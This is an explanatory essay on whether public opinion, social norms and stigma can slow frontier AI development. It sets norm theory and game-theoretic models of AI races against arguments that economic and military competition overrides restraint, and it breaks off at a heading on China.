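# How public opinion and social norms affect the pace of frontier AI development

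## What public opinion and social norms are, and what they could slow

Frontier AI means the most capable general-purpose AI systems at a given time, and the work of building their successors. A small number of companies do most of that work, and they have strong commercial reasons to do it quickly. Most Americans tell pollsters that AI is developing too fast. If public disapproval slowed the companies, that would be a form of restraint, which means developing or using a technology more slowly, or not at all, despite a strong incentive to go ahead.

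Some people believe that social norms can restrain AI, as ethical concern and protest have held back other technologies. Others believe that competition between companies and between countries will override any norm. Still others believe that public pressure changes where and how companies build AI without slowing them much. The argument is hard to follow because people use "public pressure" to mean what the public thinks, what people expect of one another, what companies promise and what the law requires.

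### Opinion, norm, commitment and law

Public opinion is what people say they think or want when asked, and surveys usually measure it. Answering a survey requires no sacrifice and obliges nobody to act. A law binds everyone it covers, and the state enforces it with formal penalties. A voluntary commitment is a company's public promise that no law enforces, such as one to hold back a model until it passes certain safety tests. A company that breaks its commitment risks only criticism and any resulting losses.

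A social norm is a rule people follow because they expect others to follow it and to disapprove of those who do not. A norm can be missing even where opinion and law both favor it. In *The Rules We Live By*, the philosopher Cristina Bicchieri (2006) imagines a country where many people personally condemn corruption and bribing officials is illegal, yet people still pay bribes and their neighbors tolerate it, so knowing that someone condemns bribery would not help you predict whether he will pay a bribe.

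Her own definition is exact. A rule is a social norm in a population if a large enough part of that population meets two conditions:

1. They know that the rule exists and that it applies to a certain kind of situation.
2. They prefer to follow it in that situation, provided that they believe (a) that enough other people follow it and (b) that enough other people expect them to follow it, and may be ready to sanction them.

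She calls the belief in (a) an empirical expectation and the belief in (b) a normative one. A sanction is any penalty that others impose for breaking a norm, from criticism to lost staff, customers or votes. Some people comply only under threat of a sanction, while others comply because they accept the expectation as legitimate.

A simple game shows why it matters that the preference in the second condition is conditional. Two players each choose to cooperate or defect. If both cooperate, each gets 3. If both defect, each gets 1. If only one defects, the defector gets 4 and the cooperator gets nothing. A player who cares only about the payoff defects whatever the other does. In Bicchieri's account, someone who follows a norm of cooperation ranks the outcomes differently: mutual cooperation first, mutual defection second, defecting alone third, cooperating alone last. That player cooperates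 if she expects the other to cooperate and otherwise defects. If the players are two AI companies and cooperating means slowing down, a norm would make each company willing to slow down if it trusted the other to do the same, but would not make either willing to slow down alone.

A poll majority for slower AI falls well short of a social norm. The people who would have to follow a norm of slowness are the executives and researchers who build frontier systems, and they are a tiny part of any national sample. "Too fast" does not specify what a developer should delay, or for how long, so it is not a rule. A poll also gives a developer no reason to think that rival companies are slowing down. It does offer some evidence for a normative expectation, because an executive who reads it learns that many people think she ought to go slower, but she may or may not care what they expect.

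On Bicchieri's definition, however, a norm can exist before anyone follows it, so long as enough people would follow it if others did. Something like this may exist among AI developers. *Why did this AI doomer moment break the internet*, by Fortune editor Lichtenberg (2026), describes an open letter of July 2026 in which more than 1,100 employees of frontier AI companies asked the US government to support tools for "deliberately pacing" AI development. People who would slow down together but not alone have good reason to sign such a letter, but so do people who merely like the idea, and the two groups can't be told apart by their signatures.

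Opinions also differ in salience, which is how much the issue influences people when they vote, buy or act. A voter can want slower AI and still choose a candidate based on the price of food. An issue is also unlikely to change votes if people see no difference between the parties on it. When the Annenberg Public Policy Center asked Americans whether Kamala Harris would have handled various issues better than Donald Trump, 24% answered "about the same" on AI regulation, the largest such share for any policy area in the survey. Among both Democrats and Republicans, 22% gave that answer, compared with 7% and 6% respectively on immigration. This is indirect evidence about salience, because respondents were comparing the two politicians, not rating how much they cared about each issue.

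### How a norm spreads

*International Norm Dynamics and Political Change* (Finnemore and Sikkink, 1998) gives the standard account of how new norms take hold. It divides the process into three stages, which it calls emergence, cascade and internalization. The two political scientists studied norms among states, mainly women's suffrage and the laws of war, so applying their account to AI companies is an analogy.

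During emergence, committed individuals try to persuade others that an accepted practice is wrong. Henry Dunant, a Swiss banker who saw the battle of Solferino in 1859, campaigned to protect the wounded and helped to found what became the Red Cross. If enough states are persuaded, a cascade begins, in which other governments adopt the norm because their peers have and they want legitimacy, esteem or a sense of belonging. People have internalized the norm once they stop debating it.

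Norms can spread slowly for decades and then quickly, as women's suffrage did. Between 1848 and 1930, twenty countries gave women the vote, all under strong pressure from movements at home. About 48 more followed in the next twenty years, including some that faced no such pressure. Finnemore and Sikkink put the tipping point at about a third of all countries, but they admit that nobody has a theory of why norms tip or a way to predict when they will. Many norms never tip. The temperance campaign against alcohol never reached that point, although it was powerful and many of the people who ran it also ran the campaigns for suffrage and against slavery.

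The strength of a norm depends partly on which states support it. The campaign against land mines gained a lot from the support of France and Britain, which produced mines, and little from countries that neither made nor used them. For frontier AI, the equivalents of France and Britain are the few companies that train the leading models and the governments with power over them. The norm against land mines spread even though the United States refused to support the treaty. That precedent is less reassuring for AI, because a single company that keeps going can still push the frontier forward.

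Stigma is the loss of standing people suffer for doing, or being linked to, something others disapprove of. Finnemore and Sikkink treat it as a sign that someone has broken a norm. Excuses are another sign. When American officials explained why they still needed land mines in Korea, they showed that they recognized a norm against using them. A taboo is a norm so strong that people hardly consider the forbidden act, whatever its benefits. The usual example is the taboo on chemical weapons. Richard Price, whose work Finnemore and Sikkink discuss, argues that these are no more terrible than other weapons, and that their association with poison, which states had already prohibited, helped to sustain the ban. If he is right, danger alone does not make a technology taboo. Training a larger AI model is nowhere near taboo at present, since companies advertise doing it.

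A new norm also has to compete with existing ones, and in the United States one of those is that the country should lead in AI. A person can easily want AI development to slow down and also want America to stay ahead. In a survey by the Pew Research Center (2026), 43% of Americans said it was extremely or very important that their country lead the world in developing AI, and 22% said it was not too or not at all important.

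### Hidden agreement

People are often wrong about what others think. In the early 1970s, a researcher asked landlords in Oregon whether they would rent to an unmarried couple. All of them said yes, but they guessed that only half of other landlords would. Bicchieri, who reports this study, explains that such mistakes can sustain a norm most people dislike, because each person assumes that everyone else follows it out of conviction. Psychologists call this pluralistic ignorance. Ishaq and Speiser (2026) found in *American Climate Perspectives Survey 2026, Vol. I* that Americans similarly underestimate how much others care about climate change.

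In *Sparks and prairie fires*, the economist Timur Kuran (1989) explains how hidden agreement can suddenly become public in a revolution. In September 1977, sixteen months before the Iranian monarchy fell, CIA analysts judged in a study that the Shah's position was very secure, and even Ayatollah Khomeini privately doubted that the Shah could be toppled. Kuran argues that people who disliked the regime hid their views, which he calls preference falsification.

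In his model each person has a private preference *x* between 0 (keep the present order) and 1 (replace it), and declares a public preference *y*. The person chooses *y* to maximize

$$V(y) = R(y) + N(1 - |x - y|)$$

Here *R* is the reward for being known to hold *y*, which grows with the number of people who publicly take the same side. *N* is the satisfaction of honesty, which shrinks as a person's public position moves away from their private one. The benefit of changing the order is left out because one person's declaration has almost no effect on the order. Each person therefore has a threshold, the level of visible opposition at which joining becomes worthwhile, and those who most want change have the lowest thresholds.

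In one of Kuran's examples, nobody opposes the government in public, and the tipping point is 20%. If people believe that opposition exceeds 20%, the most discontented oppose the government openly, which leads the next most discontented to join them, and so on until everyone has switched. If the belief stays below 20%, opposition falls back to zero. In a second example, the tipping point is 50%, but the two societies look equally calm from outside. Discontent alone is not enough to start the process. In a third example, a fifth of the population wants complete change, and still nobody says so in public.

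How far this applies to AI depends on who would be hiding their views. An anonymous poll is close to a secret ballot, so the general public's unease about AI is already on record. People with careers to protect are more likely to conceal their views. Nate Soares, of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that warns of human extinction from AI, describes such people in MIRI's *A case for courage, when speaking of AI danger* (2025). At one dinner, an elected official said he feared that superintelligence would wipe out humanity, and that it could start within three years. Members of Congress praised Soares's book privately, but none would endorse it publicly. These are an advocate's anecdotes from the months before his book came out, and he concedes that they are partly filtered.

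Eliezer Yudkowsky, his co-author, had argued earlier that there would be no "fire alarm" for human-level AI. Grace (2021) takes him to mean that no development in AI will make it common knowledge that open alarm is socially acceptable. Jacob Coxon's resignation from the AI company Anthropic in September 2026 came closer to such an alarm than most earlier events. He warned that Anthropic and its rival OpenAI were "gambling with our lives". His post passed 100 million views within days, while a very similar one by Jan Leike, who left OpenAI in 2024, had drawn 6.1 million. Three Anthropic safety researchers publicly backed Coxon.

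That looks like Kuran's mechanism, but Lichtenberg points to another possibility, which Kuran and the legal scholar Cass Sunstein call an availability cascade, in which a claim seems more plausible the more often people hear it, whatever the evidence. Such a cascade can amplify a true warning as easily as a false one, and it can make agreement look wider than it is. View counts therefore can't show whether a viral week revealed agreement about AI that people had kept quiet about or exaggerated how much agreement there was.

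### Three meanings of pace

The pace of AI can mean how fast the best systems improve (capability), how fast the computing power for them grows (compute), or how fast companies release them and people start using them (deployment). Researchers measure capability by scores on fixed tests and the length of the tasks a system can finish. They measure compute by the number of chips and the electrical capacity of data centers, and deployment by the share of people or firms using AI.

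Public pressure can slow the deployment of a technology without slowing its development. Brookings' *Putting on the brakes*, a commentary from the late 2010s, dealt with deployment and used driverless cars as its main example. In the American Automobile Association's surveys, the share of drivers too afraid to ride in one rose from about 60% in 2017 to over 70%, after well-publicized accidents. The surveys recorded only what drivers said, and passengers' fear does not prevent engineers from improving the cars.

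For compute, the closest thing to a recent figure on public pressure comes from Data Center Watch, which tracks local opposition. Lichtenberg cites its count that opponents blocked or delayed at least 75 data center projects, worth roughly $130 billion, in the first quarter of 2026. That total counts a delay of some months the same as an outright defeat. It also leaves out the projects that companies built without trouble, so it doesn't measure how fast computing power grew.

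### Where pressure could act

Disapproval slows AI development only when it influences someone who can withhold something developers need or give them orders. That could happen in five main places.

| Point of pressure | Who can press there | Pace most directly affected |
|---|---|---|
| Researchers' willingness to do the work | Staff, fellow researchers | Capability |
| Investors' money | Investors, and the voters and users whose reactions worry them | Compute |
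| Sites and power for data centers | Neighbors, local voters | Compute |
| Law | Voters, through the officials they elect | Any of the three, depending on the law |
| Companies' decisions to train or release a model | Staff, users, fellow researchers | Capability or deployment |

People who live near a proposed data center have unusually direct influence over whether it gets built, because it needs a particular piece of land and a connection to the grid. In the summer of 2026, the governors of Texas and Pennsylvania, who had both welcomed the industry, moved to pause or restrict new data centers. Their voters may have had little interest in frontier AI itself. In a Reuters/Ipsos survey that Lichtenberg cites, 77% of respondents worried about higher electricity rates.

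Staff are few by comparison, but companies cannot easily replace the best of them. A stigma on the work would do more than a single resignation, since it would also deter people who have not yet applied. Disapproval would change what investors were willing to fund only if they expected it to drive away a company's customers or bring regulation.

If enough users refuse a product, the company may delay or withdraw it. Users have less influence over training, because a company that postpones a release can keep building its next model. Refusals can therefore slow deployment without slowing progress in capabilities.

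## The case that norms can restrain AI development

In the early 2020s, many of the people who most feared advanced AI did not try to slow it down. They had worked for years on how to design a safe superintelligence, an AI far more capable than any human, but they thought it hopeless to ask others not to build a dangerous one. Katja Grace of the research group AI Impacts argued in *Let's think about slowing down AI* (2022) that they were holding persuasion to a different standard from engineering. She wasn't sure that any particular attempt to slow AI would be wise, though she tentatively guessed that it would. Her main complaint was that people had ruled it out without thinking about it.

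She uses "slowing down" to cover less funding for AI in general, a shift of people and money from riskier projects to safer ones, and a halt to some kinds of work until there are strong reasons to think them safe. Less funding would slow capability progress in general, while a selective halt could leave the pace of much AI research unchanged.

She first argues that restraint is common, listing about ten valuable technologies, including nuclear energy and human cloning, that she thinks people have held back out of caution or ethical concern. She also thinks economic incentives are weaker than they look. Alexander Fleming noticed in 1928 that a mold affected bacteria, but nobody made a serious effort to turn it into a drug until 1939, although bacterial illness killed about 300,000 Americans in 1930 alone. Penicillin is a weak parallel for frontier AI, because investors have already noticed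 what AI might be worth, but it is evidence against the belief that people build anything valuable as soon as they can.

Grace expects that if enough people condemned AI progress, this would "trickle into myriad decisions: job choices, lab policies, national laws". They would not need to understand AI. She notes that public dislike has held back genetic engineering even though most people don't know how it works, and poorly informed regulation can still slow an industry. However, such pressure is hard to direct at particular kinds of AI. A public that disliked everything called AI might obstruct medical software as much as the training of frontier models.

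She doesn't expect anyone to hold AI back forever. A delay of a year or two would still give safety researchers more time, and relations between countries might improve in the meantime. The public might also change its mind and support a longer delay. People changed their minds about covid within weeks in February 2020.

### Coordination without an agreement

Whole populations can behave alike without having agreed to anything, as Grace illustrates with some deliberately odd examples. So coordination on AI need not take the form people tend to imagine, a treaty that every country signs and then has an incentive to break.

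Almost nobody eats sand, because people know what it is and would gain nothing from eating it. If building a very powerful AI would probably kill the builder along with everyone else, well-informed people would avoid that too, and spreading good information would be enough to prevent it. This would not be a social norm in Bicchieri's terms, since each person would refuse whatever the others did.

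Hardly anyone wears Victorian clothes outside costume parties, even among people who find them more beautiful than modern ones, because it would look strange, though nobody considers it wrong. The equivalent in AI would be a researcher who stopped training larger models because colleagues had stopped and it would feel strange to carry on alone. Moral blame can have the same effect. Grace's example is sex with animals, which most people condemn so strongly that anyone who tried it would risk severe stigma.

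In her account, political correctness works differently again. A core of committed people punish certain kinds of speech, and others join in because they fear punishment for staying silent. Such a norm could survive even if very few people agreed with the reasons for it. By the same logic, it might collapse quickly, because the people who enforce it out of fear are hiding their real views, and in Kuran's model of revolutions, people can quickly abandon a position they hold only in public.

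Grace admits that the examples may seem remote from AI. Their main weakness as parallels is that people gain little by breaking these customs, for instance by wearing a bustle, whereas a company that ignored a norm against larger models might earn a great deal. They are better evidence that coordination can arise without a treaty than that it can last when breaking it would be very profitable. Her stronger evidence that it can last is that countries with quite different cultures have ended up similarly cautious about many of the technologies on her list. Few countries pursue genetic manipulation of humans, for instance, although she knows of no explicit agreement between them to refrain.

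### What each player expects of its rival

The standard reply is that if careful developers stop, less careful ones will build frontier AI first. Grace answers this with three small games. In each game, two players have 10 units of wealth apiece and can either wait or spend 1 unit to build.

In an ordinary arms race, a player who builds alone takes the other's 10 units. Each player therefore does better by building, whatever the rival does. If the rival waits, a player who builds gains 9 units instead of nothing, and if the rival builds, that player loses 1 unit instead of 10.

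Next she supposes that if either player builds, both lose everything they have. A builder now loses 11 units whatever the rival does, while a player who waits loses 10 if the rival builds and nothing otherwise. Nobody who understood this game would build, even if a rival might build first, because winning the race would kill both players.

The last game combines the other two. If anyone builds, there is a probability *p* that both players lose everything, and otherwise the arms race plays out as before. A player who builds alone can expect

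$$9(1-p) - 11p = 9 - 20p$$

and the full set of expected payoffs to one player is as follows.

| | Rival waits | Rival builds |
|---|---|---|
| Player waits | 0 | −10 |
| Player builds | 9 − 20*p* | −1 − 10*p* |

Grace works through only the case where *p* is 50%, in which building alone yields −1 and building together yields −6, but her numbers also imply a general result. If the rival waits, building is better than waiting when 9 − 20*p* is more than 0, which means *p* is below 0.45. If the rival builds, building is better than waiting when −1 − 10*p* is more than −10, which means *p* is below 0.9.

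Below 0.45, both players build, and above 0.9, neither does. Between those values, each player does best by doing whatever it expects the other to do, so both building and both waiting are stable outcomes. The players here resemble Bicchieri's conditional cooperator, who will slow down with others but not alone, except that their preference comes from fear of catastrophe rather than attachment to a norm.

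Waiting still takes a lot of trust. Suppose that *p* is 50% and a player thinks the rival will wait with probability *q*. The player's expected payoff is −10(1 − *q*) from waiting and −*q* − 6(1 − *q*) from building, so the player should wait only if *q* is above 80%. A player who thinks there is a 70% chance that the rival will wait should still build.

There are no sanctions in Grace's game, but they are easy to add. Let every builder lose a further *s* units, perhaps because good researchers quit or banks refuse to lend. Building then pays against a waiting rival if

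$$p < \frac{9-s}{20}$$

and against a building rival if

$$p < \frac{9-s}{10}$$

With *s* = 3, the thresholds fall from 0.45 and 0.90 to 0.30 and 0.60. The effect on trust is larger. At a risk of 50%, a player needs to be only 20% sure that the rival will wait, down from 80%. So a norm could both lead each developer to expect the others to hold back and reduce how sure each needs to be that they will.

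The sanction has to take effect while developers are still building the system. If it comes only afterwards, for instance in court, a catastrophe would prevent it, and *s* = 3 would lower the upper threshold only from 0.90 to about 0.86. Protest resignations by staff affect a company early enough, but a fine it expects to pay years later may not.

Grace says she made up the payoffs, and human extinction is surely worse than ten times the cost of building an AI. If each player loses 100 units in a catastrophe instead of 10, with no sanction, the lower threshold falls from 0.45 to about 0.08. The upper threshold stays at 0.9, because a player who waits still dies if the rival's AI causes a catastrophe. Persuading developers that a catastrophe would be worse than they thought would therefore make more of them willing to stop together, but no more of them willing to stop alone.

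Developers also disagree about the risk. One might put *p* at 20% and another at 50%, with the original payoffs and each knowing what the other believes. With no sanction, the optimist builds regardless, so the pessimist builds too. A sanction above 5 stops both, but one between 4 and 5 stops only the pessimist. A norm of middling strength would then leave the less cautious developer building alone, which is what critics of slowing down predict.

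Grace concludes from the wide range of outcomes in this simple game that it is far from obvious that AI developers are in an arms race. She also built a more detailed model in which each side divides its effort between speed and safety, and some of its safety work helps the other side. In one case, a player does best to work only on safety, even though the conditions seem to favor racing. An AI built without enough safety work has only a 7% chance of causing doom, the rival is putting all its effort into speed, and the rival is slightly more likely to misuse a victory. Working only on safety cuts the player's chance of finishing first from 50% to zero, but half of that work carries over to the rival, who would otherwise win without having any. This result depends on the rival using the safety work it receives, and Grace says that her models "probably aren't very good".

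### The same choice between governments

*Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues, 2026) reached a similar result for countries. The preprint has not been peer reviewed, and two of its seven authors have posts at the Future of Life Institute, which in 2025 published a call to prohibit superintelligence until scientists broadly agree that it is safe. Critics of a moratorium (an agreed or ordered halt) say racing serves each country's interest whatever its rivals do. Roussel and colleagues accept that governments are selfish and ask when a selfish government would pause.

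In the model, two states compete to build a superintelligence. The state that builds it first gains 1 if it keeps control of the system, and the other gets 1 − *W*, so *W* = 1 means the winner takes everything. If the winner loses control, both states suffer a loss *C*. A state can pause, which makes its own system safe but puts it at a disadvantage, or race, which carries a risk *r* of losing control if it wins. The model assumes that *r* is 15%, based on surveys of AI researchers.

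Let *P* be a state's chance of winning if both states choose the same policy, and let σ stand for technological uncertainty. The smaller σ is, the more reliably the faster state wins. A state does best to pause alongside a rival that is also pausing if

$$C \ge \frac{W}{r}\left(1-e^{-r/\sigma}\right)(1-P) - 1$$

and it does best to pause even against a racing rival if

$$C \ge \frac{(1-r)W}{r}\left(e^{r/\sigma}-1\right)(1-P) - 1$$

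For two evenly matched states, with *W* = 1 and σ = 0.1, these thresholds are about 1.6 and 8.9. Both states race if losing control would be less than 1.6 times as bad as winning would be good, and both pause if it would be more than 8.9 times as bad. Between the thresholds, each state would pause if it could rely on the other to do so, a situation the authors call Trust. This corresponds to the range between 0.45 and 0.9 in Grace's game.

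Unevenly matched states behave differently. Suppose one state has an 88% chance of winning when both choose the same policy. For values of *C* between about 1.4 and 3.6, the leader pauses because it has the most to lose from a catastrophe and will probably win anyway, while the state behind it races because that is its only real hope of catching up. Pressure on the leader then adds nothing, since it would pause out of self-interest. To have an effect, the pressure would have to reach the state that is behind.

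The upper threshold depends on the generous assumption that a paused state can still win, beating a racing rival about 18% of the time when the two are evenly matched. The model's "pause" is therefore closer to slow, careful development than to a halt. If a paused state had no chance of winning, it would never gain by pausing against a racing rival, however terrible the catastrophe, because both states would still face the rival's 15% risk. A real moratorium would then require trust at every value of *C* high enough to make it attractive.

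Public opinion enters the model through *C*, the cost of a catastrophe, because a government acts on its own perception of that cost. The paper cites open letters by scientists, polls, and the AI safety institutes that several governments founded in 2023 and 2024 as signs that the perceived cost is rising. It does not estimate any government's perceived *C*, and it says that the room for a moratorium currently appears limited. It also notes that treating a country as a single player hides its domestic politics. An American president faces an election every four years and may prefer a policy that brings benefits before the next one.

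### Stigma on the people who build AI

Grace regards pressure for caution as a favor to AI researchers, because few of them want to destroy the world. In a survey she cites, the median machine learning researcher put the chance that AI would destroy it at 5 to 10%. She guesses that convincing the ten most important leaders of AI companies would slow progress a fair amount, though she admits she has little evidence for this. Her list of ways to slow AI includes public reproof and stigmatizing "risky actions", but she doesn't propose shunning anyone.

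Geoffrey Miller, a psychology professor, proposes morally stigmatizing the people who are trying to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that could do any mental task a capable person can. He posted *A plea for having the courage to morally stigmatize the people* (2025) in reply to Soares's essay on courage. He argues that people direct moral judgment at other people and seldom at abstractions such as runaway competition. He also argues that if someone claims an industry is risking the lives of all our children but stays on friendly terms with the people who run it, listeners will conclude that the threat isn't real. He therefore wants critics to denounce the leaders, staff, investors and defenders of AGI companies as evil and to ostracize them. Those who later quit and told the public what they had seen would be welcomed back.

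Miller expects a moral backlash against AI development to restrain it faster than legislation would. Researchers would feel the backlash first. They are used to being admired, and they could earn a good living in computer games or cybersecurity instead. Investors already avoid tobacco and weapons companies to protect their reputations, and some might come to avoid AI companies too. Lawyers, banks and landlords might refuse AI companies as customers. Governments would find it easier to ban the work once most people thought it was wrong, as happened with human cloning. Miller thinks the stigma could start with anger over lost jobs, sexual uses of AI or a violent crime committed with it, rather than with fear of extinction.

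He cites research on intelligence, behavior genetics and sex differences as evidence that stigma can cripple a field. He thinks these areas lost students, grants and influence after years of moral condemnation. They depended on universities and public grants, and none offered salaries like those at a frontier AI company. If he is right, stigma can deprive academic fields of students and funding, but we can't infer from these cases how well it would work against an industry with customers.

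In September 2025 he took the argument to the National Conservatism conference in Washington, a gathering of the American nationalist right. In the talk, which he posted as *My talk on AI risks at the National Conservatism conference last week* (2025), he called for a "global campaign to stigmatize and ostracize anyone trying to build ASI" (artificial superintelligence). He said the United States and China were "racing off a cliff", and that once both understood this, neither would be tempted to break a ban.

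That last claim holds only if both governments believe the risk is high. Miller puts the chance that superintelligence would doom humanity at well over 50%, and says that most experts in AI safety put it at 20% or more. With Grace's payoffs, a player who put the risk at 50% would wait if its rival did, but a player who put it at 20% would build. If the catastrophe were ten times as bad, both would wait if they trusted the rival to wait. So a government may see an ordinary race rather than Miller's cliff unless it shares his estimate of the risk or of the loss.

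Other readers of Miller's plea agreed that the work was terrible but disagreed about how to treat the people who did it. One wanted critics to call a company's goal or a researcher's work evil, but not to call most researchers evil. The commenter argued that this label closes off conversation and makes it harder to change sides gradually. Miller replied that AI safety experts had kept up friendly conversation for a decade, and that some well-meaning people had joined the companies to nudge them toward caution. Meanwhile, he said, capabilities had pulled further ahead of safety and salaries had kept rising. He wrote that if polarizing the issue was ever going to help, it had to happen while critics still had some leverage.

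Another commenter worried that people would be stigmatized by mistake, because an apology wouldn't give them back their friends and reputation. He also thought someone could do great harm in one job and behave decently everywhere else. Miller answered that this was true of many harmful industries, such as the slave trade and tobacco, and that stigma was often the best weapon against them because otherwise decent people worked in them.

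One of the intended targets, who worked at OpenAI on alignment, the attempt to make AI systems do what people intend, also replied. He doubted that the tactic would deter people like him, and compared it to campaigns by the animal rights group PETA, which he didn't think were very effective. Some commenters had brought up Adolf Eichmann, an organizer of the Holocaust, in which much of this researcher's extended family died. He found the comparison abhorrent and said it made him less willing to engage with the people making it. This is only one case, and a person who has just been insulted is unlikely to say that the insult worked. Still, his reaction suggests that harsh condemnation can end conversations with the employees Grace hoped to win over.

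Critics of AGI companies also disagree about whom to condemn. Some would shun only the people responsible for frontier development. Miller agrees that engineers working on narrow systems such as self-driving cars should be left alone, but he would condemn safety researchers at the frontier companies because he thinks their work mostly makes their employers look responsible. Kaj Sotala, commenting on the conference talk, objected that Miller had set out to build a coalition and then demonized much of the AI safety community in front of his new allies. Sotala argued that conservatives who believed Miller would discount the people who knew most about the problem. Miller replied that regulation and treaties were not enough and that stigma was "the main lever of social power that we have".

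Another difficulty is that stigma hurts only people who care what those imposing it think. A researcher whose friends all work in AI and admire it may hardly notice. The researchers with the most doubts would probably leave first, and the companies would keep those with the fewest. A sanction between 4 and 5 has this effect in the game above, where it stops the pessimist and lets the optimist build alone. For Miller's strategy to work, the condemnation has to spread well beyond the people who already agree with him, to the researchers' families and social circles and to rival developers in other countries.

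### Pressure without stigma

Disapproval could also slow AI without anyone shunning a researcher, for instance by encouraging people to speak up. In the United States at the start of the twentieth century, investigative journalists attacked the great industrial monopolies partly because they knew that readers already resented them. Their articles deepened the resentment, which made still harsher articles possible and gave President Theodore Roosevelt public support for breaking up monopolies. Similarly, an employee who knows of a danger inside an AI company has more reason to leak a document or resign openly when the public is already worried, because people are more likely to listen and the personal consequences are the same either way.

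Companies may also start to say what the public wants to hear. In the early 2000s the oil company BP adopted the slogan "Beyond Petroleum", and in 2018 ExxonMobil published a report on climate risk after sustained pressure from investors. Neither company stopped producing oil. People who see some value in such gestures argue that the realistic alternative was no gesture, and that a public promise gives activists, investors and regulators something to hold a company to. Some executives may also find it uncomfortable to keep saying one thing and doing another. But an empty promise can also calm the public and relieve the pressure that produced it. A promise from an AI company therefore helps only if somebody checks whether the company kept it.

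The last route is political friction. Public opinion is usually better at stopping things than at starting them. Opposition helped defeat the attempt to repeal the Affordable Care Act in 2017 and, after years of delay, the Keystone XL oil pipeline. With AI, a city council or a state attorney general who wants to please voters can investigate a company or restrict a product without waiting for a national law. Even a failed bill may have some effect, because it shows companies that the next scandal could lead to one that passes. They may respond by spending more on safety to avoid a scandal, or they may just spend more on public relations.

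Public resistance is likely to slow the deployment of AI more than the growth of its capabilities. San Francisco and Boston banned their own city agencies from using facial recognition, which kept the technology out of some police work but did not prevent anyone from improving it. People who dislike AI but rarely think about it also give politicians little reason to act, so some advocates would rather talk about jobs and surveillance, which are easier to get people worried about, than about extinction. But the resulting measures might protect workers or limit cameras without restricting the training of frontier models.

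## The case that competition overrides norms

A norm of slow development could spread among the people who train frontier models and still fail, because anyone who broke it might gain a great deal of money or military power. In *The Future of Humanity*, the philosopher Nick Bostrom (2009) gave the most general reason to expect failure. According to his "technological completion conjecture", if scientific and technological development efforts "do not effectively cease", people will eventually obtain every important basic capability that some possible technology could provide. Society can choose which capabilities to fund first, but the others will still arrive, either by an indirect route or because better instruments and theories make the direct route easy enough to need little effort. For instance, if most researchers refused to build a superintelligence, chips and mathematics would keep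 improving until a small group could build one cheaply.

Bostrom's conjecture makes an exception if technological development ceases in general. A norm against frontier AI would not meet that condition, because a society that gave up frontier AI but continued with chemistry and chip design would still fall under the conjecture. The norm could last forever only if the conjecture were false. One way it could be false, according to Bostrom, is that people might never develop some technology they could have developed, even though other research continues. A permanent taboo on superintelligence would be an example. He supports the conjecture by reasoning about how research works, not by testing it on cases, and he accepts that someone might find it plausible and still look for exceptions.

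The conjecture also contains no date, so a superintelligence in 2030 or in 2300 would fit it. To show that norms can't slow frontier AI, a skeptic needs to explain what happens to people who hold back.

### Selection among groups

Allan Dafoe, who directs frontier safety and governance at Google DeepMind, has such an account. It comes from his doctoral research on who, if anyone, controls technological change, and he explained it in a February 2025 interview with 80,000 Hours, a nonprofit that gives career advice. It runs as follows:

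1. A technology appears that can make its users richer or stronger in war. Any group is free to ignore it.
2. At least one group adopts it and gains an advantage.
3. The groups that declined now have to compete with the adopter for land, trade or capital. They either take up the technology too or lose resources to the adopter.
4. Over time the adopters' way of living spreads, whatever most people wanted at the start.

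Dafoe writes that technology opens the door and "it's military–economic competition that forces us through". He argues that this competition sets limits on culture, including social norms, and that a group can keep whatever norms it likes as long as it can still compete.

Few groups wait to lose a war before they adopt new technology. Dafoe compares them to aircraft engineers, who test a wing in a wind tunnel instead of building planes to see which ones crash. Governments likewise imagine defeat and act to avoid it. Milner and Solstad, in *Technological Change and the International System*, argue that countries adopt new technology to avoid attack or coercion, so stronger competition among states makes leaders more willing to speed adoption.

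Dafoe's main example is Japan. Early in their rule of roughly 250 years, the Tokugawa shoguns gathered the country's gunsmiths in one place and paid them not to make guns, and as Dafoe tells it, the country lost the skill. In 1853 Commodore Matthew Perry arrived with American steamships, demonstrated their cannon, and gave the Japanese white flags to wave if they wanted a future bombardment to stop. After about 15 years of upheaval, a new government set out to learn everything it could about Western industry. Rob Wiblin, who interviewed Dafoe, pointed out that the sea had protected Japan, and that a country on the Asian steppe could not have gone without guns for so long.

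Dafoe expects competition to dominate over long periods and across many groups, but he thinks people's own ideas and decisions explain more of what a historian sees close up, such as why the bicycle looks the way it does. For competition to dominate, the technology has to give a real advantage, and rivals have to be able to use that advantage against those who refuse the technology. He thinks military competition has declined a lot in the modern era, though it still matters. He also assumes that nobody can constrain all the groups at once. If the world could coordinate, he says, it could deploy AI only as far as was safe, even if researchers had not fully learned to control it.

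His evidence covers centuries, while most proposals to slow AI concern years. Under his theory, two centuries without firearms would count as a failure of restraint, but a delay that long would be an enormous success for anyone who wanted time to make AI safe.

### England's smuggled machines

An economic version of the argument depends on how large the rewards might be. In *Explosive Growth from AI Automation* (2023), Erdil and Besiroglu of Epoch AI asked whether AI that could replace most human labor would make the world economy grow by more than 30% in a year. They put the odds of this happening by 2100 at about even. They considered nine reasons it might not happen, including that governments might regulate AI too heavily.

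A search for earlier technologies that had promised gains on this scale found almost none. The closest were the farming methods of the Neolithic and the machines of the Industrial Revolution. England banned the export of its machines and forbade skilled workers to emigrate, but from the 1780s to the 1840s smugglers took machines, blueprints and workers abroad. By the 1840s other countries were industrializing fast, and England repealed the bans as futile.

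England, however, used the new machines at home while trying to deny them to its rivals, so its bans were more like today's American controls on chip exports than a pause. The episode is good evidence that one country can't keep a very profitable technology to itself for long, but much weaker evidence about whether the countries that have a technology could agree to develop it slowly, because England never wanted to slow down.

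Erdil and Besiroglu also argue that restrictions on AI become harder to enforce as training gets cheaper. They cite an estimate that better algorithms halve the computation needed for a given result every nine months, and another that the price of computation halves about every two and a half years. If both rates held for five years, the cost of a $1 billion training run would fall to about $2.5 million. Many more people could afford one, and governments would need ever wider surveillance to stop them. But frontier researchers produce some of those better algorithms, so a norm that slowed their work would also slow the fall in cost.

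The two authors expect control of AI to resemble nuclear arms control, which has been imperfect and has not stopped the spread of nuclear weapons. They judge it "unlikely" that regulation will block explosive growth, though it may delay it. By blocking, they mean keeping growth at its historical rate for several decades, so a law that held back frontier AI for five years would not count. They concede that training looks easier to regulate than it did a decade earlier because it now requires so much computing power, and that large, visible failures of AI systems could scare people into acting.

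### The argument about China

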